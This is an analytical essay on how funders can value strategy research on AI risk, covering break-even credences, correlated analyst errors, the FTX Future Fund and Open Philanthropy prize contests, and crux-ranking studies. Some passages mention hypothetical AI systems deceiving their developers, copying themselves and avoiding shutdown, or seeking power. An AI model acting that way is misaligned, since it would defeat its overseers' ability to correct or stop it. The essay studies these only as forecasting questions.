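Brown also gives cases where results changed funding decisions. A $4 million trial of payments for vaccinating children in Nigeria found an effect 1.7 times GiveWell's best guess, and more than $100 million in further grants followed. A trial of the No Lean Season programme found much smaller effects on migration than earlier trials had, and GiveWell redirected about $5 million a year that it would otherwise probably have spent on the programme. A funder presenting its own research programme will naturally pick cases like these, so they are weak evidence of the average return. Still, GiveWell was confident enough in the approach to make 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, to inform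 later funding.

Even these models rely heavily on judgement. For a trial of eyeglasses, GiveWell had to estimate the chance that it would fund the programme without the trial. It used 60%, 70% and 80% in three scenarios, and also had to assume how much weight to give each one.

### What strategy research lacks

Statisticians can work out a clinical trial's sampling distribution before the first patient enrols. This is the spread of results that trials of that design would produce for a given true treatment effect. They can often estimate a diagnostic test's error rates too, by comparing its results with what doctors later establish. Thousands of similar patients may face the same decision, which provides more cases to learn from.

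For a report on frontier AI licensing, nobody can calculate how often a careful analyst would conclude that licensing is harmful if it were beneficial. The funder therefore has to estimate the report's accuracy by judgment, much as they estimated the probability that X is beneficial.

In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis asked 863 people, mostly economics faculty and PhD students, to predict the results of seven large randomised experiments. Across 161 pairs of policies, single experts picked the more effective one 65% of the time, and the average forecast of 30 experts did so 86% of the time. As a rough starting point, if those rates applied to the sign of X, one expert's opinion would be worth about 14 units and the average forecast of 30 about 42. But the experts were predicting outcomes like vaccination rates, which researchers could measure within the experiment. AI strategy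 involves slower effects and opponents who adapt, so 65% may be too high for one analyst, though an analyst who spends a year on a question should do better than someone answering an email survey.

A good forecasting record doesn't resolve this either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. The best short-run forecasters might still be better at judging the long run, but their record does little to help a funder choose between an optimist and a pessimist.

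The funder can at least test how much depends on the guess. Suppose the invented study is equally likely to be 80% accurate or no better than a coin toss, and the funder can't tell which. Its overall accuracy is then 65%, and its value falls from 34 units to 14.5. If the funder could find out beforehand which kind of study it was, the average value would rise to 17, because the funder would ignore the study if it was no better than a coin toss. So checking the study's quality would be worth up to 2.5 units.

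Trusting a bad study is worse than ignoring it. Suppose a funder believes that a study is 80% accurate when it is no better than a coin toss. The funder will drop X whenever the researchers conclude that it is harmful, and will lose 5 units on average, on top of the fee. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because the funder has the error rates wrong.

### Analysts who make the same mistakes

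A funder who doubts one analyst might hire three. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, and the EVSI rises from 34 units to 46. But analysts who read the same papers and start from the same assumptions will tend to be wrong together, so the extra opinions add less.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In a simple case, n analysts estimate a number with errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two analysts' errors. Their average is then as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent analysts. At a correlation of 0.5, three analysts are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number to only two. The value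 of adding more sources can therefore level off well below the value of perfect information, as Clemen and Winkler found.

The same thing happens with verdicts on the sign of X. Suppose that, with probability r, all three analysts repeat a single source's conclusion, which is right 80% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently. The correlation between their errors is then r.

| Correlation between errors | EVSI of three analysts, in invented units | Gain over one analyst |
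|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 6 |
| 0.77 | 37 | 3 |
| 1 | 34 | 0 |

If each extra analyst costs the equivalent of 4 units, hiring two more is worthwhile at a correlation of 0.2 but not at 0.5.

Otis's results are consistent with forecasters sharing many of their errors. If thirty people were each right 65% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, but his crowds were right 86% of the time. The comparison is loose because he averaged forecasts instead of counting votes. Strategy researchers may share more errors than his economists did, because their field is so small.

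Language models could add to the problem if many analysts consult them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier research for the typical range among human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, so the gap may be somewhat different if humans answered the same questions. Better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, and that some pairs of models with no publicly known connection give the same wrong answer almost every time both are wrong.

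Shared sources matter most when the analysts all agree. Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.9 that X is beneficial, then receives three reports, each 80% accurate, concluding that it is harmful. If the reports are independent, the funder's credence should fall to about 0.12, and default grants are clearly better. If all three repeat one source, the credence should fall only to 0.69, and the funder should still pick X.

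## Testing whether any answer would change the allocation

A funder whose credence that X is beneficial falls from 0.9 to 0.69 still picks X because, with the invented payoffs, X is the better choice at any credence above two thirds. This threshold is the break-even credence, at which the two options have equal expected value. If p is the funder's credence, X is worth 200p − 100(1 − p) units, or 300p − 100. Default grants are worth 100, so the options tie when p = 2/3.

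For an intervention that yields B if beneficial and H if harmful, compared with an alternative that yields D, the break-even credence is (D − H) / (B − H). The payoffs in this formula are usually guesses too. If a harmful X did 300 units of damage instead of 100, the break-even credence would be 0.8, and a funder whose credence was 0.7 would already prefer default grants.

### Running the test

Before commissioning research, a funder can check whether any plausible result would change what they do with the money:

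1. Name the person or body that will decide, and the date of the decision.
2. Write down the allocation they would choose today.
3. List the plausible answers to the research question, including "we still can't tell".
4. State the allocation under each answer, and stop if it never changes.
5. Work out the break-even credence between the current choice and its closest rival.
6. Estimate the chance that the research will move the decision-maker's credence across it.

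Suppose the invented funder's board votes on the $100 million in nine months, and the researchers who are right 80% of the time can report in six months. Today the board would pick X. It would switch to default grants only if the researchers concluded that X was harmful, which would lower its credence in X below two thirds. There is a 38% chance that they will reach that conclusion.

The value of the study also depends on how much the switch gains. After an unfavourable conclusion, default grants beat X by about 89 units, so the study is worth 0.38 × 89, or about 34 units. A result that lowered the credence only to 0.66 would move the same $100 million, but X would then be worth 98 units, so the switch would gain only 2. Judging research by how much money it moves would overrate results like this.

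Estimating the chance of crossing the threshold takes judgement, though measurements of how far evidence has moved people's beliefs about AI can help. The funder's current credence also limits this chance. People who expect to update correctly must expect their later credence to equal their present one on average, since otherwise they should change it now. So the chance of a credence rising from p to t or higher is at most p/t, and the chance of it falling to t or lower is at most (1 − p)/(1 − t). For example, a funder at 0.95 has at most a 15% chance of ending up at or below two thirds. If that funder also expects a one in three chance of dropping X, the two estimates are inconsistent and at least one is wrong.

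### Budgets that can be split

Most funders can split their money between options. Suppose the invented funder can buy X in steps of $10 million, with diminishing returns. If X is beneficial, the first step yields 29 units, the next 27, and so on down to 11 for the last, for a total that is still 200. If X is harmful, each step does 10 units of damage. The break-even credence rises from 0.51 for the first step to 0.95 for the last. At a credence of 0.7, the funder buys six steps and puts the other $40 million into default grants.

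The table shows what happens when the funder's credence moves away from 0.7. The gain is the expected improvement from changing the allocation, judged at the new credence. All figures are illustrative.

| New credence | Money moved, all-or-nothing | Gain in units | Money moved, split budget | Gain in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | None | 0 | $30 million | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | None | 0 | $10 million | 0.3 |
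| 0.68 | None | 0 | $10 million | 0.3 |
| 0.60 | $100 million | 20 | $30 million | 4.2 |
| 0.40 | $100 million | 80 | $60 million | 38.4 |

When a funder splits its budget, almost any finding changes the allocation. The study that is right 52% of the time was worthless to the all-or-nothing funder, but for a funder with a split budget, an unfavourable conclusion would cancel one step of X, which makes the study worth about 0.1 units, or $100,000 of default grants. Strong research is worth less to this funder, because splitting the budget has already limited the damage a harmful X could do. The value of the 80% study falls from 34 units to 22, and that of a perfect answer from 60 to 47. Since almost any research question would pass the test of whether an answer would change the allocation, a funder with a portfolio also has to estimate how much it would change.

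### The Future Fund's published thresholds

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published something close to break-even credences for AI. It offered prizes for analysis that changed its mind about three propositions. Beckstead, who worked there, supplied the credences and described them as betting odds he considered fair. He used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that would transform the world about as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

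| Proposition | Credence at announcement | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through losing control of it | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 1, 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

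Beckstead thought it "really possible" that the concern with AI was a misguided sideshow, that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it should work on entirely different aspects of the problem. He strongly suspected that at least one of these was right, and wrote that finding out would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If that is true, the prizes were cheap, because an argument that redirected $200 million and made it only 1% more effective would be worth $2 million, four times the smaller prize. The fund also didn't need to estimate the chance that an argument would move it across a threshold, because it would pay the largest prizes only if one did.

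Beckstead explained that the prizes rewarded large shifts because these would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. This makes sense for a split budget, where small shifts make little difference. His own credences limited how likely large shifts were. Starting from a credence of 15%, he could expect at most a 43% chance of ever reaching 35%, and at most a 20% chance of reaching 75%.

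The announcement is an incomplete version of the test, though, because Beckstead did not say where the money would go at 7% or at 35%. A 7% chance of losing humanity's future is still alarming, so a reader can't tell whether the fund would have halved its spending on AI or kept most of it. He also noted that the credences were his own and didn't necessarily represent the rest of the team or its funders. An entrant might therefore have changed Beckstead's mind without changing the minds of the people who controlled the money.

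FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the December deadline, and the fund's team resigned. There was no longer a funding decision for the essays to inform, so nobody found out whether they would have changed it. Beckstead added a personal note saying it was very unlikely that the prizes would ever be paid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2022), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, soon announced that it would run its own contest, partly so that the work people had already done would not be wasted. It published the rules the following year (Open Philanthropy, 2023), offering $225,000 across six prizes for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070.

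The contest set no numerical thresholds. An essay could win by changing a panelist's central estimate or the shape of their probability distribution. It could also win by clarifying a concept or identifying a crux, if that made it clearer what further research would be valuable. A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's view of a larger question. Judges gave 67% of the weight to changing beliefs and 33% to clarifying concepts. The Future Fund had also partly allowed for clarifying work, offering $200,000 prizes for analyses that became the standard reference or the standard critique. Identifying a crux can pass the test even if it changes no grants, as long as the funder counts choosing the next study as a decision and says which study it would now commission.

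The panelists' starting credences ran from about 10% to about 45% for AGI by 2043, the same figures at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000. For catastrophe they ran from about 5% to about 50%, a wider range than the Future Fund's 7% to 35%. Colleagues at one organisation already disagreed by more than the shifts that Beckstead had said would significantly alter his fund's thinking. Perhaps the organisation's AI budget didn't depend much on these two probabilities, or perhaps it was a compromise between people who would each have spent the money quite differently. The panel included staff from the global health side, who may have had little say over AI grants.

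Open Philanthropy received 135 submissions to its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, and most of the winners argued for less worry about AI. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft lists one winning essay arguing that financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years and another that puts the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, below 1% by default. He warns that the judges did not endorse every conclusion and sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected. He also announces a separate $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity, which he calls the best recent challenge to the organisation's AI worldview.

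When a reader asked how far the contest had changed the organisation's views, Schukraft replied that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton", even among the judges. Another reader asked which essays had changed a panelist's mind, and how, but got no direct reply in Open Philanthropy's forum thread. The Open Philanthropy grant record lists the contest's purpose and the winners' names but no changed credence or redirected grant, so any effect on grants is undocumented. Six months after the announcement, Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that the organisation was expanding its work on global catastrophic risks, and attributed the change to a "chaotic macro environment".

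The contest may still have been worth $225,000. Essays that don't change a belief can still be good evidence for it, and the judges may have learned things they never published. But the only available evidence from the contest about how strategy research affects a funder's allocation is one forum comment, which suggests a small effect.

### What funders say changed their minds

Coefficient Giving has since greatly increased its AI spending. Its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The head of that grantmaking reports expecting transformative AI sooner than before, mainly because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write code, revenue growth at the leading companies, and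 daily use of the systems. The post also gives a reason unrelated to when AI arrives, which is that a wave of new philanthropic money may be coming and organisations need time to grow before they can use it well.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the increase. The same post says that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were far off. For those grants, a better forecast of when it will arrive would not change the allocation, though it might still affect how quickly the money should go out.

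Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives a more specific account, which covers the changed belief, the changed allocation and what the funder gave up. As Coefficient's staff came to expect advanced AI sooner, they put more effort into finding founders for new organisations, and closed a request for proposals to free up the time. Staff are scarcer than money there, so a researcher running the test for Coefficient should ask what its grantmakers would do differently with their hours.

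Neither post credits a commissioned strategy study. In 2025 Coefficient closed a team that might have produced some, its cause prioritization team for global catastrophic risks. In a forum exchange that Ozzie began, the team's last leader said that the grantmaking teams had wide remits and knew their fields better, and that senior staff did not think the researchers were on track to answer their most important strategy questions. Ozzie thinks such research is under-supplied. The closure is compatible with that view, since the questions may be valuable even if a separate team was badly placed to answer them. Coefficient did not give up on strategy, since it also started a team in 2025 to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years.

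Other funders also use forecasts to explain their decisions. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, and describes this as a bet that a lot of money is about to arrive in a field with too few organisations to absorb it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, which could shrink the fortunes behind much of this giving. A commenter on a draft suggested that this might not matter, because funding would be worth much less then. If a crash would make money scarcer but also less useful, a funder might save the same amount whatever the forecast, in which case a better forecast would not change the allocation.

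Some funders have little time for this kind of analysis. Zvi (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that, as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on heuristics. A long report is unlikely to affect such decisions unless someone turns it into a rule that a hurried reader can apply.

### Wrong answers from the test

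The test can reject research that turns out to be useful later. The hypothetical study of whether X's benefit is 190 or 210 units failed the test. Suppose a new option then appears that is certain to yield 108 units. That falls between the two possible values of X, 103 and 117, so the old study now affects the choice and is worth 2.5 units. Similarly, the essays written for the Future Fund regained a chance of influencing funding when a different funder agreed to read them.

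A funder can allow for this by listing later decisions and giving each a probability. If the new option has a 20% chance of appearing, the study is worth 0.5 units today, or less if researchers could do it quickly once the option appeared. Without a named decision and a probability, "it might be useful one day" would justify any study. Research that begins without a list of possible answers needs a different justification.

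The opposite mistake is to accept research because the funder overstates their willingness to change. The 80% study is worth 34 units only if the board drops X after an unfavourable conclusion. If it would do so only half the time, the study is worth 17, and below about 29% the study no longer covers a cost of 10 units. All the value comes from the unfavourable conclusion, which the board least wants to hear, because a favourable one leaves the allocation unchanged.

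Beckstead wrote that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. He arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting short-term events, to review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of its largest prizes, the fund would pay the entrant at least $200,000. This would have protected entrants from a stubborn judge, but it would not have changed any grants. A researcher deciding whether to work for a funder can get better evidence by asking what it did the last time a result went against one of its own programmes. GiveWell, for example, can cite its response to the results of No Lean Season.

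## Measuring how informative AI questions are

The last step of the test is to estimate the chance that research will move a decision-maker's credence across the break-even point. To do this, a funder needs some idea of how far the answers to AI questions move people's beliefs. Researchers at or working with the Forecasting Research Institute have tried to measure this in three studies, all with funding from Coefficient Giving. They start with an "ultimate question", such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and estimate how much the answer to a smaller question, a crux, would change someone's credence in it. They call the result value of information, although their calculations don't include a decision.

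### Uncertainty in bits

The measure uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If someone's credence in "yes" is p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5, about 0.88 at 0.7 and 0.29 at 0.95, and it is zero for someone who is certain. Let q be the probability that the crux turns out "yes", and let p₁ and p₀ be the credences the person would hold after a "yes" and a "no". The entropy-based value of information is

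VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀),

which is the amount of uncertainty the person expects to lose by learning the answer.

Suppose the hypothetical funder, whose credence that X is beneficial is 0.70, can ask a question whose answer has a two-in-three chance of raising that credence to 0.75 and a one-in-three chance of lowering it to 0.60. The question's value is 0.881 − (⅔ × 0.811 + ⅓ × 0.971), or about 0.017 bits. The unfavourable answer would leave the funder less certain than before, but the average reduction in uncertainty over both answers can't be negative.

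Researchers often calculate the same average from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a move from p to p′ it is

p′ log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p)).

Averaged over the possible answers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a person's later credence from their present one equals the expected fall in entropy, provided their expected later credence equals the present one. Unlike the fall in entropy, the divergence is never negative for a single answer. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an election candidate whose chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after a scandal. Entropy rises by 0.53 bits, so measuring information by the fall in entropy would give the news a negative value, while the divergence is 0.74 bits.

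Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn. At a credence of 17% that AI will cause extinction, the most a person can expect to learn about whether it will is 0.66 bits, and at 0.25% it is 0.025 bits. To compare people with different credences, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) divides the value of a question by H(p), the value of learning the ultimate answer, to get the "percentage of maximum". A question that scores 5% is expected to remove a twentieth of the person's uncertainty.

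One forecaster's estimates show how the percentage behaves at low probabilities. The forecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance, but 10% if, by 2030, AI systems were shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, elections or the internet, an event the forecaster thought had a 0.5% chance of happening. With these figures, the question is worth 0.0029 bits out of a maximum of 0.0114, so it scores 25%. A question can therefore score a high percentage even when the event is very unlikely and the question provides very little information.

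### Finding informative questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviewing experts would yield better questions than those people already discuss. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events that they thought were at least 10% likely to happen by successive dates and that would raise their estimate a lot. The resulting diagram of events and probabilities is called a conditional tree. The team turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

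Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The team then chose a smaller set for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. Respondents gave the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if it happened, which together determine the probability of extinction if it doesn't. Many initially gave inconsistent answers, such as a higher probability of extinction and the event both happening than of extinction overall, and the survey prompted them to revise.

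The superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.10).

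Even at nine times as informative, the interview questions for 2030 scored low, averaging 1.2% of the maximum. The best question in the comparison had a date of 2050 and scored 6.34%. It asked whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. The best question for 2030, the one about shutting people out of bank accounts and elections, scored 3.55%. Much of that came from one forecaster who scored it at 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

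The comparison also somewhat favours the interview questions. Most had passed a first round in which the same eight people helped choose them, while the platform questions were selected for popularity. To check the effect of this filter, the team included two random questions from the bottom half of the first round. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the platform questions, so some of the ninefold advantage probably comes from filtering rather than interviewing experts. A funder could copy both steps, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that the whole process is laborious and suggest that language models might reduce the work.

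Dai and colleagues tested whether language models are good at this. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a contract serves as a probability. For each question, eight models each read up to ten related news articles and proposed one crux that should resolve within a set window of up to 30 days. Another model found out whether and when the crux had resolved. The score was the divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and the average in the 24 hours after.

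| Source of the crux | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| Five weaker models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three did significantly better than a random moment, and the margin was small. The market moved by an average of 2.7 percentage points around Claude's cruxes, compared with 1.9 points around random moments. The hindsight figure is an upper limit that no model could reach, because some of the largest price movements were surprises or noise.

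Scores correlated at 0.90 with Epoch AI's index of general capability. The strongest models tested date from early 2026, so this suggests that newer models would do better. But the correlation comes from eight models whose scores have wide, overlapping margins of error. The design also makes it hard to test the latest models, because they may have learned the outcomes of past questions during training.

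A bigger problem is that the score of a resolved crux depends only on when it resolves. One market was on whether the Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's crux was whether the group or its label would announce talks about restarting its activities. Llama 3.3's vaguer crux was whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. Both scored 0.50 bits because both resolved when the group announced its return and the market jumped.

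A good question can also lose most of its score because of its exact wording. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, several models' questions were about whether police would arrest a suspect, and these scored 0.135 bits when police arrested two. DeepSeek V3.1's question required a suspect to be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, so the question scored only 0.002 bits. Questions about AI risk also have this problem with thresholds. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of a Forecasting Research Institute report objected that one of its criteria was much harder to meet than those beside it, and would take a team of engineers by human standards.

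Dai and colleagues acknowledge that other news may have moved the market at the same time, and report that 64% of cruxes resolved "no" because nothing happened before the deadline, which usually moves prices very little. Across all eight models, the crux resolved "yes" in 32% of the cases where the ultimate question resolved "yes" and 30% of those where it resolved "no", a difference that could easily be chance. This check is rather harsh because it assumes that a "yes" on the crux should point to a "yes" on the ultimate question, so cruxes that point the other way cancel out those that fit the assumption.

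In a separate experiment, three other language models forecast the ultimate questions with and without knowing how each crux had resolved. Knowing the answers to Claude's cruxes improved their average Brier score, a measure of squared error, from 0.198 to 0.176. So the best cruxes were informative, at least for questions that resolve within months. We don't know whether the same models could find good cruxes for an outcome decades away.

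### People who disagree about AI risk

A crux can also show why people disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the sources of their disagreement. The concerned participants were domain experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

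At the start of the project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to arguments they heard during the project, which is discouraging for research that aims to persuade. Misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the groups still disagreed, because each could summarise the other's arguments well.

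To rank cruxes, the researchers estimated how much of the gap each one would close. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. When it resolved in 2030, this crux would close an expected 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. Such a finding would give the sceptics the real-world demonstration they wanted, while years without one would make the concerned group less worried.

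The 5% is an average over both answers, so one answer could still change a particular person's view a lot. But the Forecasting Research Institute gives a good reason to expect low figures. If a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

The groups' beliefs also depended on different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes tended to be about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. The ratings in *Conditional Trees* show a similar difference between the eight superforecasters, who on average put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, and 11 concerned experts, who put it at 17%. Each expert rated only some of the questions.

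| Question, shortened | Date | Superforecasters, % of maximum | Concerned experts, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or the internet | 2030 | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37 | 0.18 |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| High AI investment with poor signs of safety | 2070 | 0.54 | 10.19 |
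| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37 | 14.71 |

On the last question, learning that no aligned AGI existed by 2070 would raise the experts' estimates of extinction risk by about half on average, but lower the superforecasters' by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI of any kind. A funder advised by both groups could therefore get contradictory advice about what the same finding implies.

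These rankings are fragile because only four to six experts rated each question, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The studies also aren't independent, since all eight superforecasters had taken part in the adversarial collaboration. Clemen and Winkler's warning about dependent sources therefore applies to the agreement between the studies.

The concerned group also put more weight than the sceptics on theoretical arguments with several steps. A forum commenter suggested that the group has little choice, because it has to predict a break with history, while sceptics can point to the historical record. Another commenter agreed that this was probably the explanation but said it didn't solve the group's problem. Long arguments about the future have a poor record, the commenter argued, and one that can't bring people who have predicted well anywhere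 near its conclusion is probably not strong enough to overcome that record. This argument has some force, but it relies on skill at short-run forecasting carrying over to the long run, which the institute's 2022 tournament has not shown.

### When the answers arrive

An answer can help with a decision only if it arrives first. For the concerned experts, questions with dates from 2040 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those with a date of 2030, a statistically significant difference. The information they would find most useful therefore tends to come after a funder has to choose. Researchers can try to predict the answers sooner, but a prediction will usually change beliefs less than the event itself.

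The forecasters' claims about their own future beliefs are also still hard to check, because most of the adversarial collaboration's cruxes resolve in 2030. The full list from *Conditional Trees* has a few questions dated 2026 and 2027, including one about whether AI systems alone are writing published review articles and commercial apps, but in the longer survey the superforecasters and experts rated only questions dated 2030 or later. Some of those could resolve "yes" early, but most can't resolve "no" until the deadline. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again as questions resolve, to see whether they change their minds as much as they said they would.

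There is already some evidence that beliefs move for other reasons. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction again in early 2024, as part of a survey about combinations of cruxes. Five had not changed their estimates since July 2023, but two had roughly quadrupled theirs, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. These changes came six years before the first deadline among the questions they had rated, and may have been caused by events in between or by the exercise of thinking through the scenarios.

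### Belief movement and decision value

Even a perfect measure of how much beliefs change would not show how much a funder should pay for research. The table uses the payoffs from the funding decision to compare two invented questions about whether X is beneficial, one for a funder whose credence is 0.95 and one for a funder whose credence is 0.70.

| | Funder at 0.95 | Funder at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
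| Credence after a favourable answer | 0.98 (chance 5 in 6) | 0.75 (chance 2 in 3) |
| Credence after an unfavourable answer | 0.80 (chance 1 in 6) | 0.60 (chance 1 in 3) |
| Uncertainty removed | 0.048 bits | 0.017 bits |
| Percentage of maximum | 17% | 1.9% |
| Value if the choice is all-or-nothing | 0 units | 6.7 units |
| Value if the funder can split the budget | 0.8 units | 1.6 units |

The question for the funder with a credence of 0.95 removes almost three times as much uncertainty as the question for the funder at 0.70, and its score is nearly nine times as high when measured as a percentage of the maximum. But either answer leaves the funder at 0.95 above the break-even credence of two thirds, so the choice never changes. The funder at 0.70 switches to default grants after an unfavourable answer, which gives a one in three chance of gaining 20 units, for an expected gain of 6.7.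 Splitting the budget gives both questions some value, but the one that removes less uncertainty is still worth twice as much.

Entropy measures value for one kind of decision, a forecaster's choice of what probability to state. Suppose the forecaster's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. They do best by stating their true credence p, which gives an expected score of −H(p). Learning the answer to a crux raises the expected score by exactly the entropy-based value of information. This forecaster benefits from any change in credence, because it changes the best probability to state, but the invented funder has only two choices, and most changes in credence don't affect which is better.

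Belief movement is a better guide when a study will inform many decisions. If many funders share a credence and have equal stakes, but their break-even credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a question's average value to them is proportional to the expected squared change in credence. This is 0.0045 for the question asked at 0.95 and 0.0050 for the one asked at 0.70, so the two are worth almost the same to these funders. Dai and colleagues also calculated squared changes and found that they ranked the models much as the divergence did. Entropy gives extra weight to changes near certainty, whether or not anyone's break-even credence is there.

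The ultimate question can also be the wrong one for a particular funder. A warning sign that doubled the estimated chance of extinction might justify moving money from global health to AI, but it might not help a funder choose between licensing and technical safety work, because it could make both look more urgent. For that choice, the ultimate question should be whether licensing would do more good than technical safety work, and the best cruxes might concern how regulators behave or how quickly foreign developers catch up.

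The interview method could be adapted to such a question with little extra work. McCaslin and colleagues already collect the probability of each crux and the credence that would follow from it. If a funder also specified the payoffs of its options, it could calculate each crux's value in units of good instead of bits, then commission research on the cruxes with the highest value relative to cost.

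## Settling whether an intervention helps or harms before scaling it

Being wrong about whether an intervention helps or harms can be worse than being wrong about the size of its effect. If X were certain to help, the invented funder's worst mistake would be to spend $100 million on something nearly useless instead of on default grants. A harmful X also does damage, which grows with the budget. With constant returns, spending $1 billion on a harmful X does 1,000 units of damage.

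A funder who learns that an intervention does little good should stop paying for it, but one who learns that it does harm might pay to oppose it. Suppose other donors are backing X, and the funder could spend the $100 million opposing them, which would yield 150 units if X is harmful and minus 150 if it is beneficial. At a credence of 0.7 that X is beneficial, opposition has an expected value of minus 60 units, so the funder wouldn't choose it today. But if perfect information showed that X was harmful, the funder could gain 150 units instead of 100, so the EVPI rises from 60 units to 75.

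### Varying the harm

In the invented decision, research on whether X helps or harms becomes more valuable as the possible harm grows, but only up to a point. The table leaves out the option of opposing X and varies only the harm.

| Units of harm if X is harmful | Expected units from X | Best choice now | EVPI | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | X | 30 | 10 |
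| 50 | 125 | X | 45 | 22 |
| 100 | 110 | X | 60 | 34 |
| 133 | 100 | Either | 70 | 42 |
| 300 | 50 | Default grants | 70 | 32 |
| 1,000 | −160 | Default grants | 70 | 0 |

If the potential harm from X is below about 133 units, the funder would scale it up without research, so a perfect answer is valuable because it might stop them. Above 133 units, the funder would already avoid X, so research has no harm to prevent. A perfect answer is still worth 70 units because it has a 70% chance of showing that X is safe to fund, which would gain 100 units over default grants.

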